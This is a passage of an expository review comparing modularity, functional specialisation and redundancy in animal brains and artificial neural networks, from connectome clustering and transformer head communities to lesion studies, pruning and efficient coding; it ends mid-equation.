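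The count of 67 is less certain than the symmetry. At the level of regions, *Optimized connectome architecture for sensory-motor integration* divided the fly's brain into five modules: olfactory, auditory or touch-related, premotor, left visual and right visual. Modules can also change when researchers analyse only part of the map. *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration* analysed only the neurons that send input to one highly connected cell, and found seven groups. According to the review *Connectomes*, these groups did not match the modules of the whole map. The review treats such groups as hypotheses for experiments to test.

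The fly's modules are also connected to one another. About 30 per cent of the fly's neurons belong to a "rich club" of highly connected cells, some of which may gather signals from many places or broadcast them widely. A researcher who studied one module alone would miss the signals that reach it through these cells.

The mouse map is larger but covers much less of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* maps a cubic millimetre containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and includes recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched videos. The best-known result on its wiring comes from *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, which found that neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close their branches came to each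 other. This result describes a general tendency and does not identify specific modules.

This like-to-like rule would produce modules if neurons responded in a few distinct ways. If their responses vary smoothly instead, the rule produces something like the ring, in which every neuron connects to those with the most similar preferences and no boundary between groups is better than any other. The map also leaves out most of what lies beyond its cubic millimetre, so it could not reveal modules on the scale of the fly's, which span the whole brain.

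### Clustering the weights of small networks

An artificial network is easier to map, since its weights are all on file. Each unit becomes a node, and the absolute size of each weight becomes the strength of an edge. The first well-known studies to do this were *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) and its follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They used a score called the n-cut instead of Q:

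n-cut = Σ (strength of the edges leaving group s) / (d_s)

A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. In the two triangles, one edge leaves each group and each group's degrees add up to 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29.

To find a division with a low n-cut, the researchers used spectral clustering, which calculates a few coordinates for every node so that strongly connected nodes land close together, then groups nearby nodes. They asked for 12 groups, and the method returns 12 even if the network has no real groups. They therefore compared each network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer. Shuffling changes only how the weights are arranged, so any difference in n-cut had to come from the arrangement.

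The 2020 study trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Pruning, which removes the least useful weights, made the networks easier to cluster, but ordinary training did not appear to. Pruned networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies, even when the shuffling only rearranged the surviving weights among the surviving connections. Both the choice of connections and the sizes of their weights therefore contributed.

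These results support the third step of the argument, at least for small networks with one simple task. They also show how hard it is to find modules in an unpruned layer. If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next with equal strength, no division of the two layers has a Q above zero, so any modules have to come from differences between weights. In the fly, a typical neuron connects to only about 64 of more than 100,000 others, so the pattern of which neurons connect can also reveal modules.

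### Communities in a transformer

Large language models are transformers, whose main components connect indirectly, through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, add their output to the stream, and later components read from it. To draw a graph of a transformer, researchers first need a way to tell which components can pass information to each other through the stream.

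Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, works this out from the weights with a score that compares what one component writes with what another reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the first component writes, R is the matrix through which the second reads, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. C is 0 if the second component reads nothing the first writes, and high if it amplifies the directions the first uses most. The stream in GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 768 dimensions, so if its components were oriented at random, C² would average 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

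Before training, very few pairs of heads differed from chance by more than two standard deviations. After ordinary training, between 70 and 89 per cent did in each of seven models. Some pairs were more strongly coupled than chance would produce, and others more weakly. In the two models Wang followed through training, the stronger coupling appeared within the first thousand steps, and the weaker coupling only after that.

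Wang looked for modules among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by keeping the 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections that were unusually strong for their type and distance. The Louvain algorithm divided the resulting graph into five communities, and the result was stable across ten runs. Although the algorithm had no information about what any head did, it placed all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier appearance of the current token, in one community of 30 heads. Switching that community off removed most of the model's ability to copy, so the grouping is related to function.

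This is the best evidence here against the third step, because nobody trained GPT-2 to be modular. It is still weaker than the evidence for the fly. The algorithm settled on the same division in ten runs, but the best division of a comparable random graph might score just as well. The communities also show only which heads could communicate, and heads connected through the weights may pass little information on real text.

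The communities also don't match the parts that engineers would name. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so treating each layer as a module would split every community. Unlike neurons, these heads seem to connect disproportionately to distant ones. The typical connection crosses five layers, compared with four for all the pairs that could have connected.

Other researchers build their graphs from activity instead of weights, as in functional brain mapping. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) links each of 4,096 units to the 20 whose activity correlates with it most strongly, then searches for communities. As in the brain, units that are active together don't necessarily influence each other, so these communities are not evidence about the weights.

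### Wiring cost

Brains may be more modular than small image networks because longer connections take more material and energy in a brain, while ordinary networks are trained with no penalty on connection length. The units of an ordinary network have no positions, since swapping two units in a layer along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged.

An experimenter can give each unit a position and add a charge for wiring to the loss:

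L_total = L_task + λ Σ |w_ij| · D_ij

D_ij is the distance between units i and j, w_ij is the weight between them, and λ sets the strength of the wiring penalty. A weight of 1 across a distance of 10 adds as much to the penalty as ten such weights across a distance of 1. If a task has two halves that need little information from each other, the solution with the lowest penalty puts the units for each half close together, with few connections between the two groups.

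Salatiello reviews several experiments based on this idea. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson found that penalising connections produced modular networks even when the task never changed. A 2015 follow-up by Ellefsen and colleagues linked such modules to less forgetting. In 2023, Achterberg and colleagues favoured short connections and also obtained modular networks, as did Ziming Liu and colleagues with a method called brain-inspired modular training. Liu's networks formed sparse streams of information that reused useful features.

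The units in Achterberg's networks showed mixed selectivity, meaning that single units responded to combinations of task variables, as many neurons do. A network can therefore have clear modules even though its individual units are hard to label.

A penalty on wiring length also pushes many weights towards zero, and pruning alone made the small image networks easier to cluster. To show that distance matters, an experimenter has to compare the penalty with an equally strong one that ignores distance. These experiments show that penalizing wiring length can produce modules, but they can't prove that brains became modular for the same reason. The fly's widely spread modules suggest that short wiring is only part of the explanation.

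Cell types may be another part of it. Different kinds of neuron follow different wiring rules, and some inhibitory cells in the mouse map connect to particular types of target. The units in a standard layer all start out alike, so any specialisation has to develop during training. Some brain-like wiring does develop this way. In the study that found the like-to-like rule, recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task acquired the same tendency, about as strong as in the mouse.

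### Changing environments

A rival explanation is that modules arise because the problems an animal faces keep changing. Suppose a network receives a picture and must sometimes report whether both halves contain an object, and sometimes whether either half does. If it processes each half separately, it can switch between these goals by changing only the part that combines the two results. A network that mixes the halves from the start may have to change almost everything, so it is at a disadvantage when the goal keeps switching.

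Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that simulated evolution produced modular networks under these conditions. According to Salatiello, the effect is particularly strong when goals change but the smaller problems within them stay the same. If the smaller problems changed too, a network would gain less from keeping a part that solves one of them. A later study found that changing goals while keeping the smaller problems the same also made networks adapt much faster to new environments.

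Wiring cost and changing problems are compatible explanations for modularity. Clune's networks became modular without a changing task, so change isn't necessary, and the simulations with changing goals suggest that a wiring cost isn't necessary either. Real brains evolved under both pressures. The location of a brain's modules could help separate the two explanations. If wiring cost is the main cause, modules should be compact, whereas changing problems should favour modules that match reusable subproblems, wherever their neurons are. The fly's modules fit the first prediction poorly, but nobody has shown that they fit the second, because that requires knowing what each module does.

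The second explanation could also account for the difference between small image networks and language models. Salatiello cites studies in which training on several tasks made image networks and recurrent networks more modular. A language model's training text contains many different problems that share subproblems, such as copying a name or matching a verb to its subject. This may create some of the pressure towards modules that a single task lacks, though Wang's experiments did not test it. One could test this directly by training two copies of the same transformer, one on narrow text and one on varied text, then comparing the communities in each copy's weights with those in shuffled versions of the weights.

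## Finding modules by function and by removal

A map of connections can't show what a module does, or whether it does anything in particular, so finding functional modules requires examining what the parts do. Wang's algorithm grouped GPT-2's induction heads together, but the evidence that their community mattered for copying came from switching it off. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used small networks whose structure they could control precisely to test whether structural modules specialise. In general, they did not. Modules specialised only when the environment had meaningfully separable features, and they were more likely to do so when the network's resources were tight.

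### From selective response to double dissociation

A part of a network responds selectively if it is more active during one task than during others. This is the easiest evidence of a module to get, but also the weakest. Song, Baek and colleagues, in the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), found face-selective units in an untrained image-recognition network with random weights. Those units can't have become selective through learning to recognise faces.

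Picking the most selective units also exaggerates how selective they are, because some scored high by chance on the examples used to pick them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured selectivity as the distance between a neuron's average responses to two kinds of input, divided by the spread of those responses. In one representative language model, the best neurons for a concept scored about 6 on the examples used to select them and about 2 on new ones.

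Better evidence comes from removing the part and seeing which tasks the system then does worse. This is called lesioning in a brain and ablation in a network. Removing almost anything may do some harm, so a fair test compares the result with removing the same number of parts chosen at random. Removal can also miss a part's role when two parts can each do the same job alone, because removing only one of them has no effect.

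The best evidence of the three is a double dissociation, in which damage to X impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to Y does the reverse. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100:

| | Naming faces | Naming tools |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 96 | 97 |
| Damage to X | 55 | 95 |
| Damage to Y | 94 | 58 |

The other rows alone don't show that X is a face module. A simpler explanation is that naming faces is harder than naming tools. Suppose both tasks use the same pool of 100 neurons, none of them specialised for faces, and naming faces needs 80 while naming tools needs 40. An injury that kills 40 neurons leaves 60, which is enough for tools but not for faces. A worse injury would impair both tasks, but no injury to this pool could impair tools and spare faces, so the last row rules out this explanation.

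A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts to different degrees, but it does not prove that those parts are separate modules. Suppose neurons were arranged along a line, with each task relying mostly on one stretch and a little on the neighbouring stretches. Damage at opposite ends would produce a double dissociation, even though the line has no boundaries. Researchers need other evidence to determine where one part stops.

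### Faces and language in the brain

The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, responds more to faces than to other objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks fitted to the recorded responses of several visual areas, and the one fitted to the fusiform face area was the best at telling faces apart. This shows that the area's activity contains the right information for telling faces apart, but not that people need the area to do it.

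Injuries provide that evidence. People with prosopagnosia, often after damage to this part of the brain, can't recognise familiar faces but can still recognise most objects. The reverse is much rarer, but a patient known as CK had great trouble recognising objects after a head injury and recognised faces normally. Injuries rarely follow the borders of one area, so electrical stimulation helps link the deficit to a particular place. When doctors passed a small current through the face area of a patient awaiting epilepsy surgery, faces looked distorted to him but other things changed little.

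Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a localiser, which compares brain activity in two conditions that differ in the ability being studied. One version compares reading sentences with reading lists of non-words. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, summarise the findings. The language areas respond to both heard and written words, and to both grammar and word meaning. They do not respond in the same way to mathematics, music or computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic does not need these areas.

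Hanna and colleagues also cite critics who think this account relies too much on brain scans, or who doubt that language is separate from its uses at all. The network's location is also flexible. Language is mostly on the left in most people, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which it is on the right with no apparent disadvantage, and people who lost a whole hemisphere to surgery early in life and still developed near-normal abilities. Specialisation is therefore a normal result of development that doesn't depend on one particular piece of tissue.

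### Mixed selectivity and brain-wide signals

Individual neurons often don't fit such neat divisions. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, have mixed selectivity, like the units in Achterberg's networks. For example, one neuron might respond to a particular picture only under a particular rule.

This can be useful. Suppose a monkey sees picture A or B. Under one rule it should press left for A and right for B, and under the other rule it should do the opposite. Write the picture as x and the rule as y, each either 1 or −1, so that the correct response is x · y. Now suppose one neuron tracks x, another tracks y, and a third has to choose the response from a weighted sum of the two:

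w₁x + w₂y + b

The sum has to be positive when x and y match. Adding its values for the two matching cases cancels the weights and leaves 2b, so b must be positive. The sum also has to be negative when x and y differ, and the same addition shows that b must be negative, so no choice of weights works. The third neuron can solve the problem if one of its inputs is a neuron whose activity includes a term in x · y, because it can subtract the rest of that activity and keep the term. The four situations then vary in three dimensions instead of two. But neither "picture" nor "rule" works as a label for that neuron, and polysemantic units in artificial networks raise a similar problem.

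Signals can also spread far beyond any one region. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings by the International Brain Laboratory. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The laboratories inserted 699 probes covering 279 brain areas, and the main analysis used 62,857 clearly separated neurons from 201 of those areas.

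In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of 4 per cent of neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it, after accounting for the effects of the picture and the mouse's expectations. These neurons were spread through the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded to which side the picture was on, and they were in fewer regions. Signals about reward appeared in nearly every region, although they may partly reflect licking. The speed of the wheel could be read from activity in 163 of the 201 regions.

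Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems produce a given behaviour. This conclusion seems too strong to draw from recordings alone. Some of the activity could be a copy of a decision made elsewhere, and they note that not all activity before a movement helps to produce it. They also cite experiments in which silencing a region that carried a decision signal hardly changed behaviour. The region may only have been receiving the signal, or other regions may have been able to do the same job.

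The brain-wide map is compatible with specialised regions because lesions mostly show which parts a task needs, while recordings mostly show where information about it ends up. In the mouse data, visual signals reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but took 100 to 120 to appear in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. A small set of regions handled the picture first, and others received information about it later. Mixed selectivity is also compatible with specialisation, since the neurons in a region can respond to a mix of many variables even when only some tasks need that region.

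In 1983, the philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" in a stricter sense, for a part of the mind that handles one kind of input, works automatically and can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In a familiar illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you measure them. Fodor thought perception was modular in this sense but general reasoning was not, because it can draw on anything a person knows. If a brain region is necessary for recognising faces but its output also depends on whom you expect to meet, it is specialised but not a module in Fodor's sense. Double dissociations don't test for this kind of isolation. To test for it, an experimenter would have to change the information held in the rest of the system and see whether the part's output changes.

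### Specialisation in earlier networks

Two well-known studies found that networks could specialise without a designer dividing them up. Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to recognise both faces and objects, and according to Han and colleagues, the networks separated into one part for each. *A tale of two lexica* reports that Dobs and colleagues also trained networks of the same design on only one of the two tasks. The face-trained network was worse at classifying objects than the object-trained one, and the object-trained network was worse at classifying faces. Features that suit one task are therefore not ideal for the other, so a network that has to do both benefits from keeping some of them apart, which may explain why the networks separated.

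Yang and colleagues (2019) trained simple recurrent networks on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals and people. The networks developed groups of units, each active during only one task. Both studies used small sets of tasks chosen by researchers, so they do not show whether a network trained on ordinary text would divide similarly.

### Language units and their controls

Researchers soon applied the localiser to language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues found the units whose activity best distinguished sentences from lists of non-words. Switching off these units harmed the models' language performance more than switching off the same number of other units.

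Hanna and colleagues think this could simply reflect the unusually large activity of some units in language models. These units can have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so a search for large differences in activity tends to find them. Setting such a unit to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could harm almost any ability. A random control set would include few of these units, so removing it would seem harmless by comparison.

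Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for units that respond to grammar and checked whether their method was simply finding units with unusually large activity. They tested 67 types of grammatical contrast in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each contrast, they picked the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. When they repeated the search on different sentences, 63 to 95 per cent of the units were the same. When they assigned the labels "correct" and "incorrect" at random, the overlap was only 1 per cent. If the method simply found units with unusually large activity, the overlap should have been high with random labels too.

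Setting the grammar units to zero reduced accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. But the loss was 20.9 per cent in Gemma and only 0.8 per cent in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. Different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or between "these" and its noun, used overlapping units. Some other linguistic categories, including quantifiers, did not, so the models' divisions only partly match the textbook ones.

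A similar search for reasoning units failed. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used stories about false beliefs to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, and hard and easy sums to find units for mathematics. Across 11 language models and 5 that also accept images, removing the top 1 per cent of units did not cause significantly more harm than removing random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did more harm. Removing the mathematics units also harmed theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. One possible reason is that the search for theory-of-mind units used only ten stories in each condition. Another is that the method selects units by how they respond, not by whether the answer depends on them.

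### A double dissociation in large language models

Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one important detail, such as "the key" and "the keys", which call for "is" and "are". Each neuron then received a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect of activity on the answer

The second factor is a gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "the keys" and 0.5 for "the key", and each extra unit of activity adds 0.4 to the model's preference for "are". The neuron scores 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A neuron with the same activity for both phrases scores zero, even if that activity is very large.

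They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, each of which relies on a different network in the human brain. For every pair of tasks, they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task, replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative question, and tested the model on the other task.

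| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain (%) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is a double dissociation for every pair of domains, at least on average. Each set of neurons acts as a control for the others, since the researchers chose all the sets in the same way and at the same size. Differences in difficulty probably don't explain the result, because average accuracy before the damage ranged only from 81 to 85 per cent across the four domains. Damaging language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact, while damaging physical-reasoning neurons caused wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

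The neurons are still less neatly separated than the word "module" suggests. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, so even related tasks had mostly different top neurons. Some tasks within a domain are also near duplicates, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, which probably raises the within-domain figures. The neurons for different domains were side by side in the same layers, so the models have nothing like a separate region for each domain.

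Hanna and colleagues found less separation in five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that can perform a task when activity everywhere else is replaced with activity from a different question. Language circuits overlapped with one another only slightly more than with circuits for reasoning and factual recall (medians of 0.15 and 0.11, where 1 means identical). But language circuits did better on other language tasks than on non-language tasks, so circuits can apparently do similar work without sharing many connections. Han and colleagues add that Hanna's study grouped several kinds of reasoning together, which could hide divisions between them.

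Together these studies seriously challenge the third step of the argument, that ordinary training puts no pressure on networks to form modules. The six large models separated grammar from arithmetic even though nobody designed them to. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another, so the finer divisions may appear only once a model can do the tasks.

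Searches for neurons that serve a single language have given both clear and unclear results. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) has one of the most careful random controls. For each neuron it selected, it also shifted the activity of a random neuron in the same layer by an equivalent amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts did about 1 per cent as much damage to the target language, and they harmed other languages just as much. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the effect.

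Wu and colleagues tested neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models and found a full double dissociation in only five, although the combined effect was in the expected direction in all 17. Both results are possible if, for example, damaging the Chinese neurons lowers Chinese scores by 30 points and English scores by 10, while damaging the English neurons lowers Chinese scores by 25 and English scores by 20. Each set then harms its own language more than the other set does, but both sets harm Chinese more than English. Which language was harmed more also depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons, so a claim that one language is more localised than another may reflect the ranking method more than the model.

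### What experts specialise in

Some language models have structural modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation because most of the model is unused for any one token. Training adjusts the router to improve prediction, so the experts need not specialize in subjects such as biology or law, despite their name.

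Experts seem to have narrower functions than their name implies. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes early experts that join fragments of words, middle ones that process syntax, deeper ones that retrieve knowledge about a subject and late ones that enforce formatting. Only some resemble an expert on a subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that whole experts are not clearly divided by subject. Neurons that specialise in a subject are concentrated in a few experts, but the same neurons are often used for several subjects. During pretraining, the importance of individual neurons changed a lot, while patterns across experts stayed stable.

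Specialisation is easy to measure from the router's choices. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly each expert was used for Hebrew and for English. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of experts had a measurable preference, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. So models with the same general design can differ widely in how specialised their experts are. But a router's preference shows only that an expert is used selectively, and one that handles mostly Hebrew might still be easy to replace.

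*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* removed neurons from models, keeping one set shared across several subjects. This preserved the models' abilities better than a standard neuron-pruning method did, and about as well as removing whole experts. The experts are a convenient place to start interpreting such a model, but treating each one as a single functional module would miss much of how the work is divided.

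### Shared demands or a shared mechanism

Large language models and brains both separate language from several kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues compare this with wings, which evolved independently in birds and bats. The comparison suggests that the two systems face similar demands, but that is little evidence that they share a mechanism, since a bird's wing is made of feathers and a bat's is skin stretched between long fingers.

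Several findings support the idea that brains and neural networks specialise because they face shared demands. A brain saves energy by activating few neurons, but nothing in a standard transformer's training penalises active ones, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that interference is the common cause. A detective story may require a reader to follow the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. Separate neurons would stop these computations from disrupting one another, and would stop learning in one area from damaging another. The results of the plant task make this plausible, but the experiments did not vary the amount of interference, so they can't confirm it.

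The human-written training text might also explain part of the match. Stories about feelings use different words from problems about falling objects, so a model could separate the domains by vocabulary alone. But Han and colleagues point out that GPT-2 also represents the meanings of these words, yet doesn't separate social from physical reasoning. Their results also held when they controlled for similarity between the questions. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways.

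Showing a shared mechanism would require more specific evidence, and *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) comes a little closer to providing it. Researchers can use a language model's activity to predict a person's brain activity, and removing the model's core language parameters made these predictions worse mainly in language areas. A control that removed random parameters helped to rule out general damage as the cause. This suggests that the model and those brain areas contain related information, but they may compute it differently.

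Even when a damaged model makes errors like those of patients, the damaged units may not do the same job as the patients' damaged tissue. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models until their mistakes in naming pictures resembled those of people with aphasia. But damaging equally large random sets of units matched the patients' overall pattern of errors equally well.

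## Measuring compression in brains and networks

In the ablation experiments, switching off a random 1 per cent of a language model's units usually did little harm, which suggests that the model contains some redundancy. The brain may too. But researchers also describe brains and networks as compressing information, and a system that had compressed its information as far as possible would have no redundancy.

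A digital photograph shows how the two descriptions conflict. An uncompressed file records the colour of every pixel. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a program can replace a damaged one with a good guess. The same similarity lets a program compress the file, but compression leaves little redundancy, so one damaged byte may then spoil a large part of the picture.

If a system still works after losing parts, that is not evidence that it uses a compact code, and may be evidence that it does not. But a system can have both properties if it keeps several copies of a compact code.

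### Spare capacity in the brain

In 1987, Glassman estimated that the human brain is at least twice as large as it needs to be for short-term survival. *Training redundant artificial neural networks* (Medler and Dawson, 1994) describes his argument. His calculation used reliability theory, which engineers apply to predict how often systems with fallible parts will fail. He also cited people with hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up inside the brain and can leave much less tissue than normal. A review of 279 adults who had developed it in their first year reported normal psychological functioning, even though some had less than half the usual brain mass.

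These cases show that a brain can work well with much less tissue, but not that an ordinary adult brain could lose the same amount. *Long-term memory*, an article on memory and brain size, contrasts two explanations. John Lorber, one of the reviewers of the 279 cases, thought the brain must have a huge amount of spare capacity. Other researchers explained similar cases by plasticity, in which tissue that would normally do one job changes to do another. A brain that loses space in infancy has years to reorganise. Adults often have lasting language problems after a stroke in a small part of the left hemisphere, so adult brains don't have a spare copy of everything.

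Recovery after a brain injury is similarly ambiguous. A duplicate of the damaged part may have taken over, but Medler and Dawson mention other possibilities. A different area may have learned the same function, the patient may have found another way to do the task, or healthy tissue far from the injury may have stopped working only temporarily. Only takeover by a duplicate implies that part of the brain was redundant.

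Another objection to spare capacity is that animals rarely survive serious brain damage, so natural selection would have had little opportunity to favour spare parts. Medler and Dawson reply that recovery could be a side effect of duplication that evolved for some other reason. They cite Calvin's idea that early humans needed many timing neurons to throw accurately, because doubling the distance to a target requires eight times the precision. If the neurons' errors are independent, averaging over N of them divides the timing error by √N, so an eightfold improvement takes 64 times as many neurons. Losing one of 64 neurons would increase the error by less than 1 per cent, so each would seem dispensable even though accurate throwing depends on the whole group.

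Fruit flies provide an example of such duplication. According to Harvard Medical School's *Duplicate systems may be part brain design*, Wilson and Kazama's recordings showed that many pairs of neurons carried highly redundant signals about smells. In one brain region, these signals converge on neurons that may use the repetition to check for errors. A faint signal that arrives on several inputs is more likely to come from a real odour than from electrical noise.

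### Different parts that do the same job

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, use "degeneracy" for the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. These parts may behave differently in other situations. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup, which most people can do with either hand. Losing one hand doesn't stop them from lifting cups, but it stops them from doing many other things.

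The visual cortex seems to have this kind of backup. Many of its neurons respond to lines at a particular angle. Medler and Dawson cite a review by Swindale of experiments that shut down different layers. Blocking the main input to the middle layers silenced them, but neurons in the upper layers still responded to particular angles. Neurons in the middle layers also kept responding to particular angles when the upper layers were cooled. Swindale concluded that more than one mechanism in the cortex produces these responses. Someone who removed either set of layers and tested only for responses to angles might wrongly conclude that those layers were useless.

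Anatomical maps have the same weakness. Ghulam‐Jelani, Barrios‐Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Redundancy circuits of the commissural pathways in human and rhesus macaque brains*, found three circuits in which two routes connect the same pair of regions. Two of these circuits were reduced in people, which fits a suggestion that human brains have less redundancy than those of other animals. But anatomy alone can't show whether two routes between the same regions carry the same signals.

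Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, use "redundancy" more broadly, to mean that very different combinations of cells and synapses can produce the same circuit function. Two people's circuits might work equally well with different settings, even if neither has spare parts. This is a problem for interpretability because an explanation of one circuit may not apply to another that behaves identically, as with the two networks that produced the same skull image.

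Some people have milder symptoms than others with similar brain damage, which researchers attribute to "cognitive reserve". *Investigating dynamic brain functional redundancy as a mechanism of cognitive reserve* notes that researchers often estimate this reserve from education or occupation. Those measures can't distinguish spare tissue from flexible use of the remaining tissue.

### Pruning synapses and weights

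The human cortex has many more synapses in early childhood than in adulthood, and most of the reduction takes place by the end of adolescence. This pruning doesn't show how many of the remaining synapses the adult brain could do without. It also doesn't show that the lost ones were useless, since a child may need extra connections to learn which ones to keep.

A unit in a network can be removable because it does nothing or because it duplicates another unit. Suppose two units have identical incoming weights and send their output to the same place through weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Deleting either one changes the result, so a simple deletion test would miss the duplication. But if one is deleted and the other's outgoing weight is set to 0.8, the result stays exactly the same.

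Engineers more often prune individual weights, usually by deleting the smallest. This is fast, but a small weight can still be important. An importance measure like F, from elastic weight consolidation, is a better guide. Deleting a weight w increases the loss by roughly

½ · F · w²

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with an importance of 9 raises the network's loss by an estimated 0.045, compared with only 0.005 for a weight of 1 with an importance of 0.01, so deleting the larger weight does less harm. Like elastic weight consolidation, the estimate treats each weight separately, so it becomes less accurate as more weights are deleted.

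In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh pruned 50 to 60 per cent of the weights from large language models with about 175 billion parameters, without retraining, and the models predicted text almost as well as before. The same year, Jaiswal and colleagues tested pruned language models on harder questions that required factual knowledge, and found that some methods substantially reduced performance after removing only 25 to 30 per cent of the weights. How much can be pruned therefore depends on both the method and the test. It probably depends on training too, because Marek and colleagues' most heavily pretrained models seemed to have little unused capacity.

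Redundancy may also help a network learn, even if the network can do without it afterwards. Medler and Dawson trained small networks to guide a simulated arm from the angles of two eyes. The standard network had two hidden units. The redundant one contained five copies of that network, each with different starting weights, and combined their outputs. Averaged over training, the median error was 0.355 for the redundant networks and 0.892 for the standard ones. On a classification task, the redundant networks always found a solution, whereas the standard ones sometimes failed.

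The redundant network's advantage was smaller when Medler and Dawson allowed for its extra computation. After 200 rounds of training, its error was 1.09, while a standard network could train for 1,000 rounds with the same amount of computation and reach an error of about 0.70. With longer training, the redundant network did better even with computation held equal. The experiment used five tiny networks of each kind, but it illustrates why a part that can be pruned after training may still have been needed for learning.

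### When removal seems to do no harm

A result of "no loss" applies only to the test that produced it. If a group of units matters for one question in a thousand, a test with 500 randomly chosen questions has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such question. Even a test that includes one may show no change in its average score, because other answers can improve by chance, as in Harmon and colleagues' question-by-question comparisons.

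Retraining can also hide a part's role. Engineers often retrain a network after pruning it, and the remaining weights can learn to do what the removed weights did. If performance recovers, fewer weights are enough for the task, but the removed weights may still have contributed to it before pruning.

Duplicates can also protect a system from noise that the test doesn't include. Suppose a neuron gives the wrong output 10 per cent of the time. If the system uses the majority output of three such neurons, and their errors are independent, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent. In a test without noise, removing two of the neurons would make no difference. An interpreter can therefore safely ignore a part only after testing it on a wide range of inputs, under difficult conditions, and together with any likely duplicates.

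### Efficient and sparse codes

In 1954, the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that much of an image can be predicted from the rest of it. A point in a clear blue sky looks much like its neighbours, so it adds little information, while edges and corners are harder to predict and add more. Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early sensory processing removes much of this predictability, so that neurons use less activity to signal redundant information. Neuroscientists call this idea efficient coding.

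Information theory makes it precise:

redundancy = 1 − H/C

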